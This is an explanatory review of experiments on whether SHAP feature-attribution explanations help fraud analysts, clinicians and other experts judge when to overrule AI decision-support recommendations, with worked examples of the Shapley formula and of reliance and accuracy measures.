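# Do SHAP explanations help domain experts overrule AI recommendations well and catch model errors?

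## What does a SHAP explanation tell an expert, and what is a good override?

Decision-support systems give a prediction to a professional, who makes the final decision. Hospitals use them to flag patients at risk, and retailers to flag card payments that may be fraudulent. Many of the underlying models combine their inputs in ways that people can't follow, so designers often show an explanation alongside the prediction. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a widely used explanation method, divides a single prediction among the input features. A doctor can see, for example, how much age and blood pressure each contributed to a patient's risk score.

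The argument for showing SHAP explanations to experts is that experts know things the training data lack. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, recount a well-known case. Models meant to identify pneumonia patients at high risk of dying gave unreasonably low scores to patients with asthma. Hospitals routinely treat those patients more intensively, and the models had no data on that treatment. A doctor who sees that asthma lowered a risk score has a reason to overrule the model. Experiments can test whether experts who see SHAP values do this, and whether they also leave the model alone when it is right. The results need careful interpretation, because a display can change how often people overrule a model without improving their decisions.

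### A screen with a score, bars and buttons

Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with professional fraud analysts who review payments for a large online retailer. A model scores each payment from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approves payments that score below 500 (82.1% of all payments) and rejects those that score above 617 (3.2%), and the analysts review the rest. Their screen shows the score, the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the browser and device, and the card's history. The analyst can approve the payment, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. In some versions of the screen, a panel below these details lists the features that raised or lowered the score.

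A simplified version of that screen can show the arithmetic. Suppose the model estimates a 0.50 risk of fraud for one payment, and the system recommends declining it. The average payment has a risk of 0.20. A bar chart shows two features: the shipping address differs from the billing address (feature A, +0.18), and the customer is using a device new to the account (feature B, +0.12). The chart is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one prediction. Below it are buttons to accept or overrule the recommendation.

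### Where the bars come from

The method for computing the bars goes back to 1953, when Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models, with features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. Write $F$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the model's expected output when only the features in a subset $S$ are available. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

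$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is added to the features already present. That change usually depends on which features were added before it, so the formula averages it over every possible order, using the factorials to count the orders.

The payment on the screen has two features, A and B, which can be added in only two orders. The risk is 0.20 with neither feature, 0.30 with only A, 0.24 with only B, and 0.50 with both.

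| Order of arrival | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| B, then A | 0.50 − 0.24 = 0.26 | 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The two averages sum to 0.30, which is exactly the rise from 0.20 to 0.50. This always holds. Lundberg and Lee call the property local accuracy, and others call it additivity:

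$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i,$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction and $\phi_0$ is the base value, the model's average output. They also require consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its value must not fall. Together with the trivial condition that a missing feature receives nothing, these properties leave the Shapley formula as the only solution among methods that add up one number per feature.

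Computing SHAP values exactly is generally slow, because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million at twenty features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents a fast exact method for models built from decision trees, which are common in medicine and finance. For other models, software estimates the values.

The chart does not show how much of a feature's contribution depends on other features. In the example, the address mismatch alone adds 0.10 and the new device alone adds 0.04. Another 0.16 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally between them. An analyst who reads +0.18 beside the address mismatch cannot tell that almost half of it depends on the new device. Lundberg and colleagues developed separate interaction values for pairs of features to recover this information, but a chart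 with one bar per feature leaves them out.

The length of a bar also depends on both how heavily the model weighs the feature and how unusual the feature's value is in this case. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value is $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the average. In such a model, a patient with average blood pressure gets a bar of zero for it, however heavily the model weighs blood pressure.

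A SHAP bar also doesn't show what would happen if somebody changed the feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution, which divides a prediction among the features, from causal analysis, which concerns the effect of an intervention. They also note that SHAP values depend on how the software treats absent features.

For overriding, the most important fact about a SHAP chart is that its bars add up to the model's output whether that output is right or wrong, so a false alarm gets as complete a chart as a true one. The expert can use the chart as evidence against the recommendation only by combining it with other knowledge, such as that the customer has just moved house.

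### From one case to the whole model

A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many cases. The usual SHAP version takes the local values for every case in a dataset, drops their plus and minus signs, and averages them for each feature. If the signs were kept, a feature that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half would average out to zero. A bar chart then ranks the features by this average.

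Ranking features by average magnitude hides rare but large effects. Suppose one feature moves the predicted risk of each of 100 patients by 0.08, up for some and down for others, so its average magnitude is 0.08. A second feature lowers the risk by 0.03 for 95 of the patients and raises it by 0.57 for the other five, so its average magnitude is 0.057. The second feature ranks lower, yet it may determine the recommendation for those five patients.

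Lundberg and colleagues found that in a mortality model trained on 79 features from 14,407 Americans, many medical test values mattered little for most people but a great deal for a few. A global bar chart therefore gives an expert little help with the payment or patient on the screen, though it may still be useful for judging whether the model as a whole relies on sensible features. To show the direction and spread of the effects, Lundberg and colleagues used a summary plot, which draws one dot per person for each feature.

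### When overruling pays

Once the expert presses a button, there are four possible outcomes for a yes-or-no decision.

| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The expert accepts | Right decision | Wrong decision (over-reliance) |
| The expert overrules | Wrong decision (harmful override) | Right decision (productive override) |

An expert whose decisions stay in the top left and bottom right cells shows appropriate reliance in the simplest sense. The table works only when there are two options. A doctor choosing among five diagnoses can overrule a wrong recommendation without correcting the error, by picking another wrong diagnosis.

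*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how these four outcomes determine accuracy. The final decision is right in cases of correct acceptance and productive override. The model alone would have been right in cases of correct acceptance and harmful override. Since correct acceptances count toward both totals, the expert and model together are more accurate than the model alone exactly when productive overrides outnumber harmful ones.

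For reading experiments it helps to put this in terms of rates. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $c$ the share of its wrong recommendations that the expert overrules, and $h$ the share of its right ones that the expert overrules. Final accuracy is $a(1-h)+(1-a)c$, and this exceeds $a$ when

$$(1-a)\,c>a\,h.$$

Overrides improve accuracy only if the expert overrules more wrong recommendations than right ones. This is harder when the model is more accurate, because there are fewer wrong recommendations to catch. If the model is right 80% of the time, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones four to one, so the expert must overrule wrong recommendations at more than four times the rate of right ones. At 95% accuracy, the expert must overrule them at more than nineteen times the rate.

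Consider 100 payments and a model that is right on 80 of them. Two analysts, Ines and Paul, review the same payments.

| | Ines | Paul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productive overrides (20 possible) | 10 | 5 |
| Harmful overrides (80 possible) | 16 | 4 |
| All overrides | 26 | 9 |
| Correct final decisions | 74 | 81 |

Ines catches half of the model's errors but gets six fewer cases right than the model, because she also overrides 16 correct recommendations. Paul catches only a quarter of the errors and gets one more case right than the model. If an explanation led Ines to decide as Paul does, her accuracy would rise from 74% to 81%, but a researcher who counted only the errors caught would call the explanation harmful because her over-reliance would rise from 10 cases to 15.

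It would be just as mistaken to conclude that the explanation made her better at spotting errors. Someone who overruled 26 recommendations at random would average 64.4 correct decisions out of 100, and someone who overruled nine at random would average 74.6. Overruling less therefore adds about ten correct decisions here without any skill, which is more than the whole difference between Ines and Paul. Schoeffer and colleagues point out more generally that an intervention can raise accuracy merely by getting people to accept more recommendations.

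Complementarity requires the expert and the model together to do better than either would alone. If Paul would have got 85 payments right without the model, his 81 with it is a loss, even if it beats the model. *In Search of Verifiability*, a 2023 review, notes that explanations based on feature importance rarely produce complementarity.

The comparison so far treats every error as equally bad, but fraud teams do not. Blocking an honest customer risks one sale and perhaps the customer's later business. Letting a fraud through costs the retailer the goods and a surcharge, and may attract more fraud. Suppose that all 20 wrong recommendations were to approve a fraud, that every harmful override blocked an honest customer, and that a missed fraud costs five times as much as a blocked customer. If a blocked customer costs one unit, Ines's overrides save 50 units and cost 16, a gain of 34, while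 Paul's save 25 and cost 4, a gain of 21. Ines is now the better reviewer, and remains so whenever a missed fraud costs more than 2.4 times as much as a blocked customer.

Accuracy counts all errors equally, so Amarasinghe and colleagues instead measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. Few medical or legal settings have such a convenient unit, but there too, accuracy is informative only to the extent that errors are equally serious.

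### Override rates, weight of advice and trust ratings

The override rate is the easiest quantity to collect, since the system logs every click, but on its own it is a poor measure of decision quality. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a person who overrules three of a model's ten recommendations, seven of which are right. Final accuracy is 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on whether three, two, one or none of the overruled recommendations were wrong.

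The override rate does become informative at the extremes. If a model is right 80% of the time, anyone who overrules more than 40% of its recommendations must do worse than the model, because only 20 in every hundred recommendations are wrong. Below 40%, they could do better or worse than the model.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the advice, and eight reported how often people switched to it. Neither measure reflects whether the advice was right.

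Tasks that call for a number, such as valuing a house, need another measure. Weight of advice is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}.$$

Say an appraiser first values a house at 200,000, sees a model's figure of 240,000 and settles on 230,000. The weight of advice is 0.75, whatever the house later sells for. If it sells for 250,000, the appraiser's error has shrunk from 50,000 to 20,000, but if it sells for 210,000, the error has doubled from 10,000 to 20,000. So if SHAP values raise the weight of advice in an experiment, they make people follow the model more closely, and whether that is good depends on how the model's errors compare with the appraiser's.

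Trust ratings are even less direct evidence, because they record an attitude rather than a decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's scores on a trust scale with their agreement with a language model's advice. The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement, which, as noted above, does not measure correctness. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to trust the system less, and one of them said they checked because they distrusted it. Low trust in that group may well be a sign that they were using the system well.

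People can believe an explanation helps them even when they make worse decisions with it. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a simplified paper-to-reviewer matching task, with stand-ins for the real decision-makers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped, but their decisions were significantly worse than those of people who saw only the model's score.

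### Measures of appropriate reliance

A better approach is to measure responses to right and wrong advice separately, but this can still mislead. If a doctor ignores the model's advice and is right on 80% of cases, with errors unrelated to the model's, she will "accept" 80% of its right recommendations and "overrule" 80% of its wrong ones. Her reliance will look excellent even though she never used the advice.

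Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, close this gap by asking for a decision before the advice appears and another one after it. They drop the cases where the first decision already matches the advice, because nobody can tell there whether the advice made a difference. Two ratios remain:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
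- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held on to the right answer.

Both run from 0 to 1. The ignoring doctor scores 0 on relative AI reliance and 1 on relative self-reliance, which describes her accurately.

Their own experiment shows why it is better to measure the two kinds of reliance separately. About 200 lay participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with or without highlighted words from LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. The explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant result. Relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within chance. So the explanations seem to have helped people take good advice but had no measurable effect on their resistance to bad advice. Average trust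 barely moved, from 4.45 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change.

The participants were not experts and the method was not SHAP. The researchers also chose the reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them, although it was right on 86% in general. Final accuracy on this sample is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use, where wrong advice is much rarer.

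*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with explanations in plain language, reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance, a combined score, by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, people overruled it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The rise in the combined score therefore gives no reason to think that people had become better at spotting bad advice.

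Asking experts to decide each case before they see the AI's recommendation, and again afterwards, measures the influence of the advice more cleanly, but the setting differs from the one where they will use the system. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many workplaces show the recommendation together with the case, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance case by case. An analyst who makes three productive and six harmful overrides on the same 100 payments gets 77 right, three fewer than the model, which suggests that she should have relied on it more. Yet 17 of her 23 errors came from accepting wrong recommendations, which is usually called over-reliance, so she seems to rely on the model both too little and too much.

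Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the model when its recommendation differs from their own judgement. They compare the person with an ideal reasoner, who picks the better of the two answers as often as the available information allows. They divide the person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

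Suppose the model alone gets 80 cases right, the person alone gets fewer, and the ideal reasoner gets 90. An ideal reasoner who had to side with the model exactly as often as the participant does would get 88. The participant gets 82, two more than the model alone but eight fewer than the ideal. Of those eight, two are reliance loss (90 − 88) and six are discrimination loss (88 − 82).

What an explanation should do depends on whether people accept a model's answers too often or accept them on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which crowd workers answered law-school admission questions with a model's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations brought no improvement because people relied on the model too much. The reanalysis found that the workers did side with the model somewhat too often, but that this lowered their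 performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions, so telling the workers to trust the model less would not have helped much.

On this account, an ideal reasoner who already has the case and the recommendation would gain nothing from an explanation, because it contains no new information about the truth. Real experts are not ideal reasoners, so SHAP values may help them notice or use something they would have missed, but the values can help in no other way. SHAP values describe how the model reached its output, not how often such outputs are right, and Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations of how reliable the outputs are might serve people better.

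### Why experiments need a prediction-only condition

However well an experiment measures decision quality, it needs a group that sees the model's prediction without the explanation to show whether SHAP caused any improvement. Suppose doctors get 70% of cases right alone, 78% when they see the prediction, and 78% when they see the prediction with SHAP values. An experiment that compared only the first and last figures would report a gain of eight percentage points from "explainable AI", even though the prediction alone accounted for all of it.

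Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a prominent earlier study in which anaesthesiologists used a model with SHAP explanations during surgery. They argue that the study gave good evidence that the system as a whole could help, but no evidence about the effect of the explanations, because no group saw the model's scores alone. Their own fraud experiment included such a group, and two others in which analysts saw random or irrelevant explanations. Those two groups can show whether the content of an explanation matters or whether any plausible explanation would have the same effect.

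*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) compared people's answers with and without SHAP values. The screen showed the base value, the model's confidence score and the case's features on the left, and the SHAP values on the right. The prediction-only condition left out the right half and changed nothing else. In the first experiment, students saw each case without SHAP values and then again with them, so a changed answer might have come from the second look rather than from the explanation. In the next experiment, one group saw one set of cases with SHAP values and another set without, and a second group saw the reverse.

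That design removes the second look, but people who alternate between displays may carry habits from one to the other. For instance, they may learn from the SHAP values which features the model uses and apply that knowledge when the values are gone. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They distinguish the effect of seeing assistance for the first time from the effect of having grown used to it, and the two effects can be opposite. An expert may study the bars closely in the first week and stop looking at them by the tenth, a change that an experiment lasting one afternoon would miss.

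## Do experts follow the model more often when they see SHAP values?

They sometimes do, but few experiments have isolated the effect. In one experiment, 63 hospital clinicians ordering blood before surgery moved further towards the model's advice when they saw SHAP values, and further still when a clinical interpretation was added. In another, with 86 intensive-care doctors, a different kind of explanation moved prescriptions no further than the model's suggestion alone. Both experiments measured how far decisions moved, and movement can make a decision better or worse.

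### Blood orders before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in npj Digital Medicine, tested surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They read short patient cases, made a decision, saw the output of a decision-support system and decided again. One version of the system gave only its result (the prediction-only condition), another added SHAP values, and a third added both SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. Every clinician used all three versions, with six cases for each. The order varied between clinicians so that practice and tiredness would not favour one version.

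The table gives the average weight of advice, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption).

| Group | Clinicians | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faculty | 11 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| Fellows | 9 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.135 |
| Residents | 43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.004 |
| Medical departments | 24 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.001 |
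| Surgical departments | 20 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.670 |
| Emergency departments | 14 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.001 |
| Other departments | 5 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.368 |
| Everyone (approximate) | 63 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 | |

The group sizes and the bottom row are calculated from the published subgroup averages. The starting point of 0.50 is ordinary for doctors. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) found that general practitioners (GPs) estimating cancer risk gave equal weight, on average, to their own judgement and an algorithm's.

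For example, suppose a faculty member would order two units of blood and the system recommends six. At the average weights for faculty, the final order would be about 3.4 units with the result alone, 4.3 with SHAP values and 4.9 with the clinical interpretation as well.

Each p-value comes from a test of whether the three versions differ at all, so a low value doesn't show that SHAP values made a difference by themselves. Among residents, SHAP values raised acceptance by 0.08, and the clinical interpretation raised it by another 0.14. The study's main conclusion is that the clinical interpretation raised acceptance above both other versions. Acceptance barely changed among clinicians in surgical departments, but there were only 20 of them and their scores varied widely, so the result doesn't show that explanations have no effect on surgeons.

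How to interpret these results depends on whether any of the advice was wrong. The study's abstract mentions no deliberately wrong recommendations, and none of the outcomes it lists (acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability) depends on the advice being right. If all the advice was right, over-reliance was impossible, because a clinician who adopted every recommendation without reading it would have made perfect decisions. The experiment would then show that explanations can stop clinicians from discarding good advice, but not whether they help clinicians catch bad advice. If some of the advice was wrong, the averages combine changes that improved decisions with changes that made them worse.

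### Doses in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctors chose an hourly dose of fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 more under four conditions. In one, they saw only the patient's data. In the other three, they also saw either the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the doses suggested by a system called the AI Clinician, or those suggestions with an explanation.

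Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw only the data. When doctors also saw the explanation, the difference was 85 ml an hour. Vasopressor doses differed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. So the suggestion had a clear effect, and the explanation had no measurable further effect. But individual shifts in fluid dose varied a lot, with standard deviations of 83 and 60 ml an hour, so the explanation could still have a modest effect in either direction.

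The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests doses for each group. The screen listed the five features on which the patient came closest to the group's average, rather than SHAP values. This list shows a doctor why the system put the patient in that group, but unlike a SHAP chart, it doesn't show which features pushed the output up or down, or by how much. The null result is therefore weak evidence about SHAP, though it shows that adding a list of "important features" isn't enough to make doctors follow a system more closely.

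The outcome also differs from weight of advice. Nagendran and colleagues counted a change of 50 ml an hour the same whether the dose went up or down, and they compared different doctors treating the same patient, not one doctor before and after the advice. Their measure therefore shows how much a display changes prescribing, but that change is not necessarily all towards the suggestion.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises the clinical literature as showing that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but do not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. The intensive-care result, from one of the larger experiments with practising doctors, is an exception to the claim that explanations change this weight.

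### Unsafe advice on a simulated ward

The same research group then built a more realistic setting, with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports on 19 intensive-care physicians who wore eye-tracking glasses while treating six simulated patients with sepsis. The physicians chose doses, saw a recommendation with explanations, and then confirmed or changed their doses. Four of the recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe, with extreme over- or underdoses.

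Four explanations appeared together: a sentence on how much better the recommended action was than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important features, and the three most influential training examples. The researchers do not describe any of these as SHAP.

The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) against 704 when it was safe. Fixations on the individual explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference the study was too small to distinguish from chance. The physicians evidently noticed something odd about the unsafe recommendations, but there is no clear sign that they turned to the explanations to find out what it was.

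The physicians might have had little to find in the explanations. For each patient, the researchers showed the same explanations with the safe and the unsafe recommendation, so the explanations couldn't help a physician tell which one they had received. Every group also saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations made physicians follow the advice more or less. It also provides little evidence about how physicians would respond to an explanation that did reflect a model's mistake.

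The 19 physicians came from a sample of 38, and the glasses failed to collect usable data from the other 19. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38. The physicians said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They were good at spotting advice this extreme, but the study had no prediction-only condition, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped.

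### Partial movement

Festor and colleagues also calculated an influence score with the same formula as weight of advice. It did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, even though there was a large difference in how often physicians would have stopped them. The score is a ratio, so it can be the same for very different changes in dose. Suppose a physician starts at 0.10 units of a drug. If the system recommends 0.20 and she moves to 0.11, her score is 0.1. If it recommends 0.60 and she moves to 0.15, her score is again 0.1. She rejects most of the advice both times, but changes the dose five times as much in the second case.

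Experts can also move toward a model's advice without changing their decision. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, showed 157 GPs an algorithm's risk score for patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The GPs' inclination to refer changed 26% of the time, but their decision switched entirely only 3% of the time. SHAP values may likewise raise weight of advice but change few final decisions when the choice is yes or no. When the decision is an amount, such as a blood order or a drug dose, any shift toward the advice changes what the patient receives.

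Doctors may also follow only part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn describe 24 intensive-care clinicians who often followed one part of a sepsis recommendation while rejecting or delaying another. Explanations generally raised their confidence in the AI, but how much they agreed with its recommendations varied.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of adaptation in a much larger experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They gave 228 critical-care physicians different formats of advice, but did not test SHAP. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% among unaided physicians. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. The quality of the advice did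 affect how often they picked a neighbouring plan, with a slightly different dose of fluid or vasopressor. Physicians who saw good advice picked a neighbouring plan less often than unaided physicians did (21.3% against 48.7%), while those who saw poor advice tended to pick one more often (38.8% against 25.5%). A physician who moves halfway towards poor advice may therefore be correcting it, but an average weight of advice would not distinguish her from someone who half-trusts everything.

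### Liking SHAP, opening it and acting on it

Clinicians tend to like SHAP charts. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Each saw the same patient case with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals (changes to the patient's values that would change the prediction) and a rule listing conditions sufficient for the prediction. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. Many praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview, and ten said the chart matched their own clinical assessment.

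Nobody in that study made a treatment decision, so it can't show whether the chart would have influenced one. It does give some reason for concern, because nine participants answered favourably about SHAP when interviewers asked what the explanation revealed about the prediction's accuracy. A SHAP chart looks just as complete when the prediction is wrong, so it contains no direct information about accuracy.

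Preferences also depend on format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested members of the public and medical students and found that format often mattered more than content. Its participants tended to prefer text, but several of the German cardiologists preferred a chart because they could read it faster.

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) followed 156 nurses at a hospital in Taiwan during the second half of 2023, after the hospital introduced a scheduling system with SHAP values. The hospital recorded how often the nurses opened the explanations. By the third month, 148 nurses had adopted the system, but only 82 (52.6%) opened the SHAP explanations at least once per scheduling cycle. Yet 122 nurses (78.2%) said that the explanations had helped them understand their shifts, and 111 (71.2%) said that the explanations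 had increased their trust. At least 40 nurses therefore reported a benefit from explanations that they did not open every scheduling cycle. Some may have learned enough from one look, and others may have liked knowing that an explanation was available.

Nurses who viewed the explanations more often were more satisfied (correlation 0.456), but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at them. Shia and colleagues did not test whether nurses understood the charts, and no group used the system without SHAP. The SHAP values explained a model that predicted how much work each nurse could take on, but separate optimisation software built the schedule. The study measured how staff responded to their schedules, not how often experts overruled a recommendation.

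The blood-ordering experiment gives the most direct evidence that experts can like SHAP explanations without following the model much more, because it measured both in the same people. In surgical departments, satisfaction with the explanation rose from 17.95 with the result alone to 25.65 with SHAP values, and trust rose from 25.05 to 28.95, but weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.50. Across the whole sample, clinicians with higher trust and satisfaction tended to accept more of the advice, so the ratings are somewhat informative. But a hospital that surveyed only its surgeons' satisfaction would have badly overestimated the effect on their decisions.

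Nagendran and colleagues found no link between how useful the 86 intensive-care doctors rated the explanations and how closely they followed the explained suggestions. In the eye-tracking study, usefulness ratings also did not predict how much physicians looked at the explanations.

### Why the results differ

Nagendran and colleagues suggest that doctors may already have trusted the AI's suggestion as much as they were going to, so the explanation could add nothing. The blood-ordering results partly fit this idea. Faculty and emergency departments gave the least weight to the result shown alone, and that weight rose the most when SHAP values were added. But clinicians in surgical departments started at a weight of 0.48, which left plenty of room for an increase, and SHAP values didn't raise it. The intensive-care doctors' trust doesn't seem to have peaked either, since their average likelihood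 of using such a system, on a five-point scale, was 2.55 among doctors in training and 2.16 among senior doctors.

Implausible features are another possible explanation. Several of the intensive-care doctors said the listed features made no physiological sense. A feature could make the list just because the patient's value was close to the group's average. In the heart-failure interviews, by contrast, the most prominent bar was for NT-proBNP, a blood marker that cardiologists already associate with heart failure. Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* also wanted explanations that fit their own way of thinking. If doctors follow a model more when its explanations look familiar, the effect of SHAP values will vary with the model and the patient, and an average over many cases may hide both increases and decreases in how often doctors follow the model.

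Experts can also have trouble with the units. Seven of the 15 cardiovascular professionals were confused at some point about what the explanation showed, and one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." The interviewers cleared this up with a brief explanation, but clinicians on a busy ward may not get one. For many yes-or-no models, software reports SHAP values in log-odds, so equal steps do not mean equal changes in risk. A bar of +0.7 raises a patient's risk from 50% to about 67%, but from 5% to only about 10%. Industrial engineers had similar difficulties in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026). They skipped the detailed breakdowns and went straight to the recommendation, and the researchers eventually removed the raw SHAP values. The clinical interpretation in the blood-ordering experiment may have worked partly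 because clinicians didn't have to translate the values themselves, although it also gave them more to read and perhaps more reason to agree.

That last possibility, persuasion, is that people follow advice more simply because it comes with reasons, whatever those reasons are. Nagendran and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with non-clinicians in which explanations increased the influence of AI advice, but good explanations increased it no more than poor ones. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) found possible signs of the same effect in clinical staff. Those who agreed with a tool took a median of 38 seconds per case when it gave an explanation and 48 seconds when it gave only a score. They may have been faster because they checked less, or because they had practiced, since the explained cases always came after the unexplained ones.

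In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), ten clinicians assessed SHAP and two other explanations of a model that predicted whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. A thesis by Orlowska from the same project reports that the clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, although it had classified only half of the cases correctly. They must therefore have accepted a wrong prediction in at least 36% of decisions. The project compared explanations only with one another, so the clinicians might have followed the model just as often without any.

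Unlike the fraud experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, the blood-ordering experiment had no group that saw random or irrelevant explanations, so the rise from 0.50 to 0.61 could reflect either understanding or persuasion. Clinicians may have checked the SHAP values against the patient's condition, or they may have been reassured just by seeing a chart.

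## Do SHAP explanations make experts' final decisions more accurate?

Three studies have compared SHAP values with the prediction alone on cases where the researchers knew the right answer. None found a statistically significant gain in accuracy. The evidence is limited, because one study tested students and the other two tested the same three fraud analysts. Other experiments with explained predictions report clear gains, but they either had no prediction-only condition or used a different kind of explanation.

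### Students judging alerts

Weerts and colleagues studied alert processing, which means deciding whether a case flagged by a model is a true or false alarm. Students stood in for the experts, so the researchers chose topics that students know something about. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates on a machine-learning course looked at people whom a model had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year, based on five census features. They judged whether each classification was right, first without SHAP values and then with them.

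Accuracy was 59% without SHAP values and 61% with them. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.35), but a small experiment can miss a real effect, so Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test. It ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more in either direction, which means SHAP values changed these students' accuracy very little, if at all. The students didn't find the task easier with SHAP values either. They rated their mental effort at 4.74 on a nine-point scale without them and 4.81 with them.

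The second experiment was less precise. Its 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students, judged a model's predictions about which secondary-school pupils would pass mathematics. Again SHAP values had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.76). But for someone who would get 60% of cases right without SHAP values, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy with them runs from roughly 42% to 80%, so this experiment alone could not exclude a large benefit or a large harm. Weerts and colleagues had also expected SHAP values to help more when they matched human intuition, which they measured with a separate group of 20 students, but they found no sign of this.

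The participants did read the charts. One pupil's SHAP chart had a large bar for the number of absences. Eleven of the 29 participants who saw the chart mentioned absences when they explained their answer, compared with two of the 20 who did not see it. SHAP values drew attention to features that people would otherwise have overlooked, but this did not lead to more correct answers.

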